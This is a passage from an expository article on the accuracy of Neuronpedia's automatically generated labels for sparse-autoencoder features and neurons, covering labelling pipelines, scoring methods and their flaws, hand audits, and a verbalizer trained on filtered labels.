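Neuronpedia also publishes recent labels by method, which gives a rare view of raw output. In the method *np_acts-logits-general*, the labelling model receives short snippets around the strongest activations and the ten most promoted tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote all 20 recent labels listed for this method, for one transcoder in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. "Browser developer tools" and "legal representation" fit the snippets beside them. One label is just "M", and another is "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira".

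For one of the 20 features, the site stored hundreds of words of Gemini's reasoning as the label. The feature's top tokens included "Lookout", "something", "locked" and "time". Gemini restates its instructions, tries several patterns and breaks off without an answer. The instructions call for 3 to 20 words and no lists of tokens. The feature may have no simple pattern, and "unclear" would have been an accurate label. A length check would have caught this label.

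These 20 labels may be worse than average. Their features have index numbers from 261,789 to 262,135, at the end of a dictionary of about 262,000. In the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues checked, low-index features fire more often. If the same is true of this transcoder, the 20 features are among its rarest, and a labelling model may have had fewer examples to work from.

Labels can also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that it had refreshed many Gemma Scope labels with a method designed for newer reasoning models. The refresh covered 26 dictionaries with about 1.6 million features in total, roughly 5% of the number in Gemma Scope's main release. Differences between labels across the suite may therefore reflect the labelling method as well as the features. For a study that depends on particular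 labels, keeping an export is safer than relying on the live pages.

The choice of labelling method can make a big difference to how specific the labels are. Lin and colleagues found that existing methods gave unhelpful labels, such as "snippets of code", to parts of a small model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. They wrote a new method for Python, which gave more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable". The problem was easy to notice in this model because "snippets of code" would suit every part of it, but the same label might look informative in a general language model.

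Scores would help readers find weak labels, but Lin and Chanin note that labelling with a leading model can be expensive and that scoring costs even more. This may be why a page such as the monkey feature's has no scores. They added three cheaper scores based on natural language autoencoders, models that translate activations into text and back, but rated one as working poorly and the other two as okay.

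### The neurons added in November 2026

In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million "community explanations". Neurons were the site's original subject. Their labels avoid one weakness of feature labels because they don't depend on anyone's dictionary, but the old difficulty that a neuron may be polysemantic remains.

Researchers dispute how many neurons are like this. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that bad tools had made neurons look harder to understand than they are. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that people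 may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. It is unclear whether the essay was connected to Neuronpedia's upload.

It is also unclear from the announcement's headline and the front page whether people wrote the 1.3 million explanations or generated them with language models. The front page uses "community" as a badge for whole releases, including the neurons, which Neuronpedia credits to itself, so the badge is little evidence of who wrote the labels. Feature pages credit the account that requested a label separately from the model that wrote it, so a label from a member of the public could still be machine-written.

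Language models probably wrote most of the 1.3 million labels, given how many there are. Players of the 2023 game produced about 1/130 as many. At one minute per label, writing them all would take over 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. If all the labels belong to the new neurons and no neuron has more than one, they cover about 15% of the upload.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a separate project, records what neurons do instead of what activates them. For each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in one model, it publishes the model's replies to "Who are you?" with the neuron's value pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The library tests only one question, so a neuron with no visible effect on these replies could still affect answers to other questions.

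The November announcement also introduced ICA Lens, which uses independent component analysis, an older statistical method, to find directions in a model's activations. Like SAE features, these directions need labels. *ICA Lens* (2026) presents the method as a faster alternative to training an SAE, with competitive results in probing tests.

### What the counts leave out

| Date | Neuronpedia's figures |
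|---|---|
| By early 2024 | Over 10,000 labels from players |
| March 2025 | 11 models; over 60 million features; over 50 million labels |
| January 2026 | Over 64 million features for Gemma 3 alone |
| November 2026 | 43 models listed; 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million community explanations announced |

Neuronpedia's front page still offers a search of 50 million features and other vectors. The current total must be higher, because the Gemma 3 features alone exceed that number. If Neuronpedia kept everything it had in March 2025, adding those features brought the total above 124 million. Most likely nobody has updated the figure. It matches the number of labels in March 2025, which would make sense because a search by meaning can only find features with labels.

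All these totals measure how much the site has stored, so a label that many researchers have checked and relied on counts the same as one nobody has read. The totals don't show how many labels have scores, how many labels people have corrected, or how often anyone returns to a label. Votes could have supplied some of this information, but they were scarce even in the game, where players wrote over 3,000 labels and cast a little over 500 votes during the test period.

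The totals also don't show how people use the labels after downloading them. *SAEVerbalizer Data* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Neuronpedia's labels for a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary as reference explanations in a dataset for research on generating labels. This saved the researchers from labeling the features again. They applied a stricter quality standard to two of their three sets of features, which was sensible because the labels vary in quality. If a reference label is wrong, a new method can lose credit for describing the feature correctly.

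## Experiments that score machine-written labels

Nobody could check tens of millions of labels by hand, so most of the evidence about their accuracy comes from experiments in which one language model writes a label and another tests it. Each label gets a score, and researchers average the scores to compare labelling methods or dictionaries. Other researchers have since tested the scores, with mixed results.

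### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline at the research group EleutherAI that works in five steps:

1. Run the model and its dictionary over a large sample of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature fires.
2. Pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens each on which the feature fires.
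3. Put marks around the activating tokens and list their activation strengths after each snippet.
4. Ask a language model to describe concisely what the marked text has in common.
5. Store the reply as the label.

The labelling model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers put the cost at $200 per million features.

Some features drop out at step 1. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, on average 15% of the features at each layer never fired in the sample, and about another 15% fired no more than 200 times. The sample used passages of 256 tokens, but the dictionary was trained on passages of 1,024. With the longer passages, only 5% never fired, so a feature can lack a label because of how the text was sampled.

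The choice of snippets in step 2 affects how broad the label is. Paulo and colleagues compared several choices on more than 500 features. They tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong, and 100 that did not. Labels based only on top-activating examples were short and specific, but they missed many weaker activations and scored lower on average. Labels based on the whole range covered more, though some were too broad to be informative. Neuronpedia's main methods use top-activating examples, so its labels probably describe strong activations better than weak ones.

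Beyond a certain point, using a stronger labelling model does little to improve scores. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about the same as labels written by a person. However, Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it.

### OpenAI's simulation score

The idea of scoring labels automatically came from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read lists of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a label. It then simulated the neuron by using only the label and a text to predict the activation on each token. Each prediction was an average of the possible values from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave each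 one.

The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$, over all tokens $t$ of all the test texts together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The test set mixes top-activating texts with random ones, because random texts alone would contain few activations to predict.

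OpenAI reported in its announcement, reposted as AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found a mean score of 0.160. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used a stricter test, which required a neuron to fire on all the texts that fit its label and on no others. Even the labels to which GPT-4's scoring assigned the most confidence had high error rates.

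Later methods score much higher. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by generating 25 candidate labels for each and keeping the one with the best simulation score. Their labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human-written labels. Selection probably explains part of this lead, since the human-written labels were not chosen by score.

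A label can get a high simulation score without being specific enough. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an example that the OpenAI team had noticed in 2023. A neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score. The standard test would seldom reveal this mistake because random texts rarely contain "stop". Suppose the test set has five top-activating texts, each with one activating "stop", and five random texts without the word. The label "stop" then predicts every activation and scores 1. If we add five texts with other uses, such as "bus stop", the score falls to about 0.70, assuming each text has 20 tokens and every activation is equally strong.

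### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argued that a label should above all distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that don't, since an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text. They proposed several scores based on this idea, of which detection and fuzzing are the most widely used. In detection, a judge model reads the label and a whole text and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge decides whether the label describes the marked tokens.

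| Score | The judge model's task | Estimated cost for 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict an activation for every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide whether the text activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 | 0.69 |

The costs are based on 100 texts per feature, with Llama 70B as the judge. Simulation is this cheap only if the judge predicts all the tokens in one pass, which requires probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. Predicting one token at a time would cost $18,700.

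The human ratings cover 81 labels. Raters saw a label and a text and chose one of four options, from "not related" to a full description of the activation. The correlations are good evidence that the scores measure something people also notice. They are weaker evidence that the scores detect broad labels, because the raters judged whether a label fits a text, and a broad label can do so.

Detection and fuzzing are more informative together. If a feature fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word 'bank'" would do well in fuzzing, where the marks usually fall on the right word. It would do worse in detection if the test included texts about money. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

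Even cheap scoring costs more than labelling. On these estimates, detection for a million features would cost $5,880, almost 30 times the $200 for writing the labels, although the two estimates may not use the same prices. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a smaller project, in which labelling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost $45. Chen searched Neuronpedia for dictionaries with fuzzing runs stored at scale and found only one, for GPT-2 small.

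### Labels for features that prepare the next word

Some features are easier to understand from the text that comes next than from the text on which they fire. In June 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced *np_max-act-logits*, a method for labelling such features. Neuronpedia had mainly used OpenAI's method until then. The new method also gives the labelling model the tokens that the feature promotes most and the tokens that come immediately after its strongest activations. If the tokens that come after have a pattern, the model writes a label that starts with "say".

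With the old method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled one feature in a Gemma 2 2B transcoder "citation numbers". With the new method, the labelling model was also given the next token, which was always "8", and it labelled the feature "say 8". The feature's promoted tokens were unrelated to that number, so they did not help. Promoted tokens were useful for another feature, whose old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. Its top promoted tokens were all cities, and its new label is "cities".

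Neuronpedia ran the method on the Gemma 2 2B transcoders for the model's last ten layers (16 to 25), where promoted tokens should be most reliable. The method also calls for very short labels. For a third feature, it replaced a 23-word description with "sounds".

Lin gave these three examples but no scores, so they show that the method can fix some labels but not how often. Lin also warned that it might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, although he had not yet found an example. A label such as "cities" is also ambiguous, because it could describe either the text before the feature fires or the words the feature promotes. Detection tests only where the feature fires, so it can't confirm the second reading.

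### Why a label can score well and still be too broad

Consider a feature that fires on 1 text in 1,000. A judge using its label catches 90% of those texts and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. In 100,000 texts, the counts would be:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

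Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates, 90% and 95%, so the label scores 92.5%. But the feature fires on only 90 of the 5,085 accepted texts, or about 1.8%. This low rate doesn't show up in a detection test because the test usually has equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't. With 100 of each, the judge would accept 90 texts correctly and 5 wrongly, so the feature would fire on about 95% of the accepted texts.

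How much this matters depends on how a researcher uses the label. If they see the feature fire and then read the label, it will fit the text nine times out of ten, but if they predict that the feature will fire on a text because it fits the label, they will nearly always be wrong. Even a label that fits may be too vague to help. The label "text" would fit every activation, though a detection test would identify that extreme case by giving it a balanced accuracy of 50%.

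Testing on a natural mix of texts would avoid the problem, but it would take about 100,000 texts to get 100 that activate this feature, so researchers balance the test instead. The usual sample of 100 non-activating texts is also too small to measure low error rates. For half of the texts accepted in the natural mix to be true cases, the judge could wrongly accept only about 0.09% of the non-activating ones. With a label that leads the judge to wrongly accept 1% of them, the judge has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a sample of 100, even though only about 8% of the texts it accepts in the natural mix would be true cases.

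A solution that takes fewer resources is to test labels on harder non-activating texts. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and these close negatives were better at proving labels wrong. For the neuron that fires on "don't stop", a sentence about a bus stop would be a close negative. Paulo and colleagues had also said that the choice of non-activating examples needed further work.

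Other papers also address overly broad labels. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an early score for a feature's effect on output was easy to game with a label broad enough to cover every candidate token. The data filter for *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels, gives low scores to vague labels such as "important words". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes testing a label against features with similar activations, because one label often fits many features.

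### High scores without reading the label

Chen found a more basic problem in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs. The right answer is often visible from how the test items look. The study covers 500 random features of the GPT-2 small dictionary and 1,001 runs. The activating snippets are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is almost always marked. In the non-activating snippets, the marks fall in the same few places, and almost never on the ninth token.

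Someone could therefore do well without looking at the label, by saying yes whenever the ninth token is marked. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from its code and guess which version it had used. If the marks in the non-activating snippets were placed randomly instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly ahead. A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids that uncertainty, and it scored 0.969.

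OpenAI's simulation data has a similar flaw. Each neuron's five top-activating texts come first in the file, and predicting activity on every token in those texts gives a mean score of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 from GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it didn't see the order of the texts.

There is some evidence that the judges ignored the clue in the test data. For each of three judge models, Chen found 16 items in which the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer. The judges usually answered these correctly, but 16 items per judge are too few to settle the matter. Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 features on the stored snippets and on ordinary passages cut at random places, using a commercial model called Jev. The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the passages, but the features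 ranked fairly similarly on both (rank correlation 0.73). The passages were also longer and included a different mix of examples, so the clue may not explain the whole fall.

Shuffling the labels is a simple way to check whether a judge uses them. When Chen gave Jev the wrong label for each feature on the ordinary passages, Jev's score dropped from 0.331 to 0.013. This shows that Jev used the labels and that some current scores contain information about them. The stored scores may still be good enough to rank labels roughly. But a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is not by itself evidence of a good label when a rule that ignores the label can do better on the same items.

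### Random models and random directions

An accurate label can also describe a feature that tells us little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped.

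Labels for a random transformer's features may score well because the transformer still gives the token "dog" the same starting vector every time, and later layers can preserve part of it. An SAE can learn a feature for that pattern, and "the word 'dog'" would be an accurate label. A control experiment by Heap and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector each time, the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

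The labels on the random models' features could therefore have been correct, but their high average score is not evidence that the SAE had found something the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract concepts. In random models, features at every depth fired on only one or a few tokens. Fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference because a label for a single word can score as well as a label for an abstract idea.

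The overlap also depends on model size. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low scores, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random model and measuring abstractness separately, but they don't conclude that the scores are useless.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B in several ways:

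- **Frozen decoder:** every feature's direction stays at its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each feature fires stay random, and training can change only the firing thresholds and the directions.

Researchers used GPT-4o mini to label 200 features from each dictionary, then tested each label on 50 activating texts and 50 random non-activating ones. With BatchTopK SAEs, labels averaged 0.88 accuracy for the soft-frozen dictionary and 0.90 for the normally trained one. They concluded that a high score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The frozen dictionaries also did well in tests of finding concepts and editing facts.

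The soft-frozen directions are less random than the name may suggest. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value has a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. More importantly, the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was free to learn. A detection score tests only when a feature fires, so an encoder that has learned to fire on recognisable patterns can produce good labels even if the directions are nearly random. When the encoder was frozen, the labels were much worse and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the score was sensitive to randomness in the part of the SAE it measures.

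Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with 3,200 known features, so they could check the SAEs' directions against the true ones. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

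### Separating bad labels from bad features

A reader can't tell from a low score whether to rewrite the label or give up on the feature. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) address this in *FADE* with four measures that each check a different part of the match between a label and its feature.

| Measure | Test | Meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts from the label. Do they activate the feature more than random texts do? | The label is too imprecise to produce activating texts, or it is wrong |
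| Responsiveness | A judge looks for the concept in natural texts. Do texts with it activate the feature more than texts without it? | The concept does not separate strong activations from weak ones |
| Purity | Using the same ratings, do strong activations come only from texts with the concept? | The feature also fires on something else |
| Faithfulness | The researchers change the feature's activation. Does the model write more about the concept? | The feature does not produce the concept in the output |

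Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text without it. If $P$ is 0.9, the score is 0.8, and if $P$ is 0.5, the score is 0. Purity is the average precision of texts ranked by how strongly they activate the feature. If only the first and third texts in the ranking contain the concept, the precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which gives a purity of about 0.83.

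In one example, a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" is labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts is unlikely to use the expression. The feature is fine, but its label needs rewriting. Another feature has a label that correctly names its main concept, but its purity is low because it also fires on other things. A better label might list the other meanings, but the feature would still not stand for one concept.

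Puri and colleagues used the measures to check the neuron labels that Choi and colleagues had chosen by simulation score. Many of these labels had low purity despite high simulation scores. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and had below-average purity. Puri and colleagues then wrote new labels for the same neurons. These had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity, which shows that the original labels were at least part of the problem.

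A low purity score on its own, however, could come from a polysemantic feature or from a label that leaves out part of what the feature does, and a researcher may have to try another label to find out which. FADE also relies on a language model to judge whether a concept is present. GPT-4o mini, a common choice of judge, matched GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, but only 45% of those it rated as partially containing it.

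A unit with several meanings can have several labels. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the texts that activate a neuron into groups, writes a label for each group and revises it using the neuron's real activations. It found an average of two to six concepts per neuron in three models. The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in most cases. Each label covers only one group of texts, so these scores aren't directly comparable with scores for a single label that covers all the texts that activate a neuron.

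### Whether features fire on new examples

When a text fits a label but doesn't activate the feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may fail to activate on a text it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for the second problem without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short texts that activated a feature and asked it for 10 similar new ones. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

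One experiment tested a dictionary of about a million features from Gemma Scope, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity, but some did not despite scoring well on the usual measure, automated interpretability. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and automated interpretability score was only 0.24.

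To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations, people compared 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. People therefore saw little difference between texts that activated these features and texts that didn't.

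The results may not hold for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and excluded 79% because they were too rare or stopped firing when the examples were shortened. They point out that this may have favoured simpler features. The 82 weak features are about 6% of the high-scoring ones in the remaining group, and that share could be higher or lower among the excluded features.

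In early trials of the experiment, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting some samples, the researchers thought some labels were too general and led GPT-4.1 mini away from the pattern in the examples.

Low sensitivity matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" fires, a researcher can read the request to check, but if it doesn't fire, the researcher can't conclude that the request was harmless without knowing how often the feature misses harmful ones. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, both in Gemma Scope and across seven types of SAE. The more specific features in a wider dictionary may therefore miss more of the texts they appear to describe.

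## Inspections of published labels by hand

Scores from a language model can't show whether a person would accept a label after reading the examples. Two studies from 2026 come closer. In one, people compared features' examples with their Neuronpedia labels. The other counted how often the same label appeared on different features, using labels that experts had written by hand.

### Two hundred features from one dictionary

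The *SAEVerbalizer* team wanted to train a model to write labels, using Neuronpedia's labels as training data, and first checked how reliable those labels were. They took 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of about 262,000 features for the layer 31 residual stream of the 27B chat model. They read each feature's top-activating examples and judged whether the examples had a coherent pattern and, if so, whether the label described it.

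| Result | Features | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |

The 22 inaccurate labels did not describe a pattern that people could see in the features' examples, so a better labelling model might fix them. The 155 features without a pattern are mostly a problem with the dictionary, because no short label could have summarised their examples. Even a perfect labelling model would only have raised the share of features with an accurate label from 11.5% to 22.5%.

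Some of the 155 features may still have a meaning that their top-activating examples don't reveal, for instance if they make a particular next word more likely, as the "say 8" feature does. So 77.5% is the share that these readers couldn't interpret from the examples, and the share with no meaning could be lower.

With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the 11.5% runs from about 8% to 17%. The share of accurate labels among the 45 coherent features is less certain, with an interval of 37% to 65%. How the labels were judged is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. The researchers relied on their own judgement and gave no rate of agreement between inspectors, so it is hard to know how strict they were. Their paper also argues that labels based on examples are often superficial, and a poor result supports that argument.

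Earlier hand checks of other dictionaries found far fewer unreadable features. Dunefsky and colleagues found 4 among 50 SAE features, and He and colleagues found about 10%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the models, layers, dictionary widths and standards of judgement all differed. The 77.5% figure may be right for layer 31 but a bad estimate for Neuronpedia as a whole.

A random sample also gives every feature equal weight, however rarely it fires. The researchers noticed that good labels were more common at low index numbers, where Matryoshka training tends to put the more frequent features. The features that fire on a text entered on Neuronpedia are mostly frequent ones, so their labels are probably better than the sample suggests. This doesn't apply to searches of the labels by meaning, because the results can include any feature with a matching label.

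### How many labels passed a filter

After the inspection, the researchers used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to select labels for training. The filter worked in two stages:

1. Qwen read a label and up to 12 examples, with the strongest token marked in each. It decided which examples fit the label, then rated the consistency of the pattern and the specificity of the label from 1 to 5. A label passed if both ratings were at least 3 and at least 75% of the examples fit.
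2. Qwen reread the surviving labels with up to eight examples and stricter instructions. A label now needed ratings of at least 4, and 87.5% of the examples had to fit, or seven out of eight. For a "gold" standard, which the researchers used only in testing, both ratings had to be 5.

The researchers read 50 of the labels that passed and found them generally consistent with their examples, though they didn't report how many were wrong.

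The paper doesn't state how many labels passed, but the sizes of the training sets give a range. The researchers reserved 2,200 labels from each dictionary for testing and trained on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 of the rest, depending on how many were available. A dictionary that could supply 12,000 but not 24,000 therefore had at least 14,200 but fewer than 26,200 labels that passed.

| Largest training set | Dictionaries | Share of features whose labels passed |
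|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1B layer 13; 4B layer 17; 27B layer 31 | 5–10% |
| 24,000 | 1B layers 7 and 17; 4B layers 9 and 22; 27B layers 40 and 53 | 10–19% |
| 48,000 | 1B layer 22; 4B layer 29; 27B layer 16 | At least 19% |

Inspectors accepted 11.5% of the labels at layer 31, and Qwen accepted 5% to 10% under a criterion that also required labels to be specific. These results fit fairly well, which makes it less likely that the inspectors were unusually harsh. But layer 31 had the fewest passing labels of the four layers from the 27B model, and layer 16 had at least 1.9 times as many. In all three models, the dictionary about halfway through the layers had the fewest, so the inspectors probably examined one of the weaker dictionaries.

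These shares count a feature as a failure if Neuronpedia had no label for it, which could make some dictionaries' labels look worse than they are. Even so, in most of these dictionaries, at least four in five features had no label that met the standard. A share of 5% is about 14,000 labels, more than players wrote in the entire 2023 game. A filter like this could make a poor set of labels much more useful if people can see which labels passed.

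### Training a model on the labels that passed

The trained model, called a verbalizer, is a copy of Gemma 3 that writes a label from a feature's direction without seeing any examples. The researchers gave it a fixed prompt asking for a concept and added the direction to its activations on the last four tokens, at the layer the dictionary came from:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector on one token, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors on those tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the average length is 100, the added vector has length 20. Training changed only the later layers, so that they would produce the Neuronpedia label from the added direction.

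The researchers then tested the verbalizers on features left out of training. Qwen compared each new label with the one on Neuronpedia and counted them as agreeing if they meant the same thing, one was broader than the other, or they were closely associated. This is a lenient test, since "animals" and "dogs" would count as agreeing.

| Dictionary and training set | Agreement, training standard | Agreement, gold standard | Agreement, gold standard and low index |
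|---|---|---|---|
| 27B layer 16, 48,000 labels | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| 27B layer 31, 12,000 labels | 39.4% | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| 27B layer 53, 24,000 labels | 26.7% | 24.5% | 51.5% |
| 4B layer 9, 24,000 labels | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| 1B layer 22, 48,000 labels | 5.5% | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The agreement at layer 16 is some evidence that the filtered labels are right. Neuronpedia's labels came from the texts that activate each feature, and the verbalizer's came from the direction alone, so where the labels agree, two kinds of evidence led to similar descriptions. The two are only partly independent, because the verbalizer was trained on other Neuronpedia labels and could have learned their patterns. The researchers say that agreement doesn't establish that either label is correct. Labels from an untrained Gemma agreed only 1.6% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because that model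 had never learned what a Neuronpedia label looks like.

Where the two labels differed, the verbalizer's was sometimes more precise. For a feature whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer wrote "forever". A user who relied on the Neuronpedia label might expect the feature to fire on "permanent". For another feature, whose strongest token was always "nasty", Neuronpedia had "describing bad or unpleasant things" and the verbalizer wrote "nasty". Because the researchers selected these cases, these cases don't show how often the verbalizer is better.

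The most encouraging result for reuse is that the verbalizer for layer 16 reached 36.4% agreement after training on only 1,500 labels, compared with 52.3% with 32 times as many. At a minute per label, checking 1,500 by hand would take 25 hours, so a small research group could prepare a verified training set and use it to draft labels for the rest of a dictionary, though people would still have to check the drafts.

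The labels were also somewhat useful beyond their own dictionary. Without further training, the layer 16 verbalizer labeled a 65,000-feature dictionary at the same place in the model, and 64.4% of its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. The test features were different, so this figure doesn't show that the verbalizer did better on the new dictionary. On low-index features, agreement was 56.5%, compared with 80.5% for the original dictionary. The method doesn't require matching individual features, which helps when a new dictionary has no labels.

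Transferring directions to another model's verbalizer was less successful. The researchers trained a linear map from the smaller models' activations to those of the 27B model, then gave the mapped directions to the 27B verbalizer. For the 1B model, agreement was 18.2%, barely above the 17.6% from its own verbalizer. For the 4B model, agreement fell from 37.6% to 32.8%.

### The expert labels from *Sparse Feature Circuits*

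An accurate label can still fail to identify a feature if it also fits many other features. The best evidence on this comes from labels that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) wrote for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study of which features a model uses for a given task. The study used their own dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The researchers compared pairs of sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured a feature's indirect effect:

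$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = a') - m(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after the first sentence, and $a'$ is the feature's value in the second. If replacing the feature's value in the first sentence with $a'$ changes the preference from −2 to −1.5, the effect is 0.5. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients and kept the features with large estimates.

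They set the threshold partly to keep the number of features to label manageable. For sentences where a relative clause separates subject and verb, this left 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, including error terms for what the dictionaries failed to reconstruct. The labels describe what a feature fires on, such as "plural nouns", or what it does, such as "promotes singular verbs".

Hand inspection was clearly useful in another experiment. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by using gender. They then used Neuronpedia's interface to read the pages of the features it relied on, and removed the ones they considered irrelevant to the profession. In Pythia, they removed 55 of 67 features. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at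 predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to guessing. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect.

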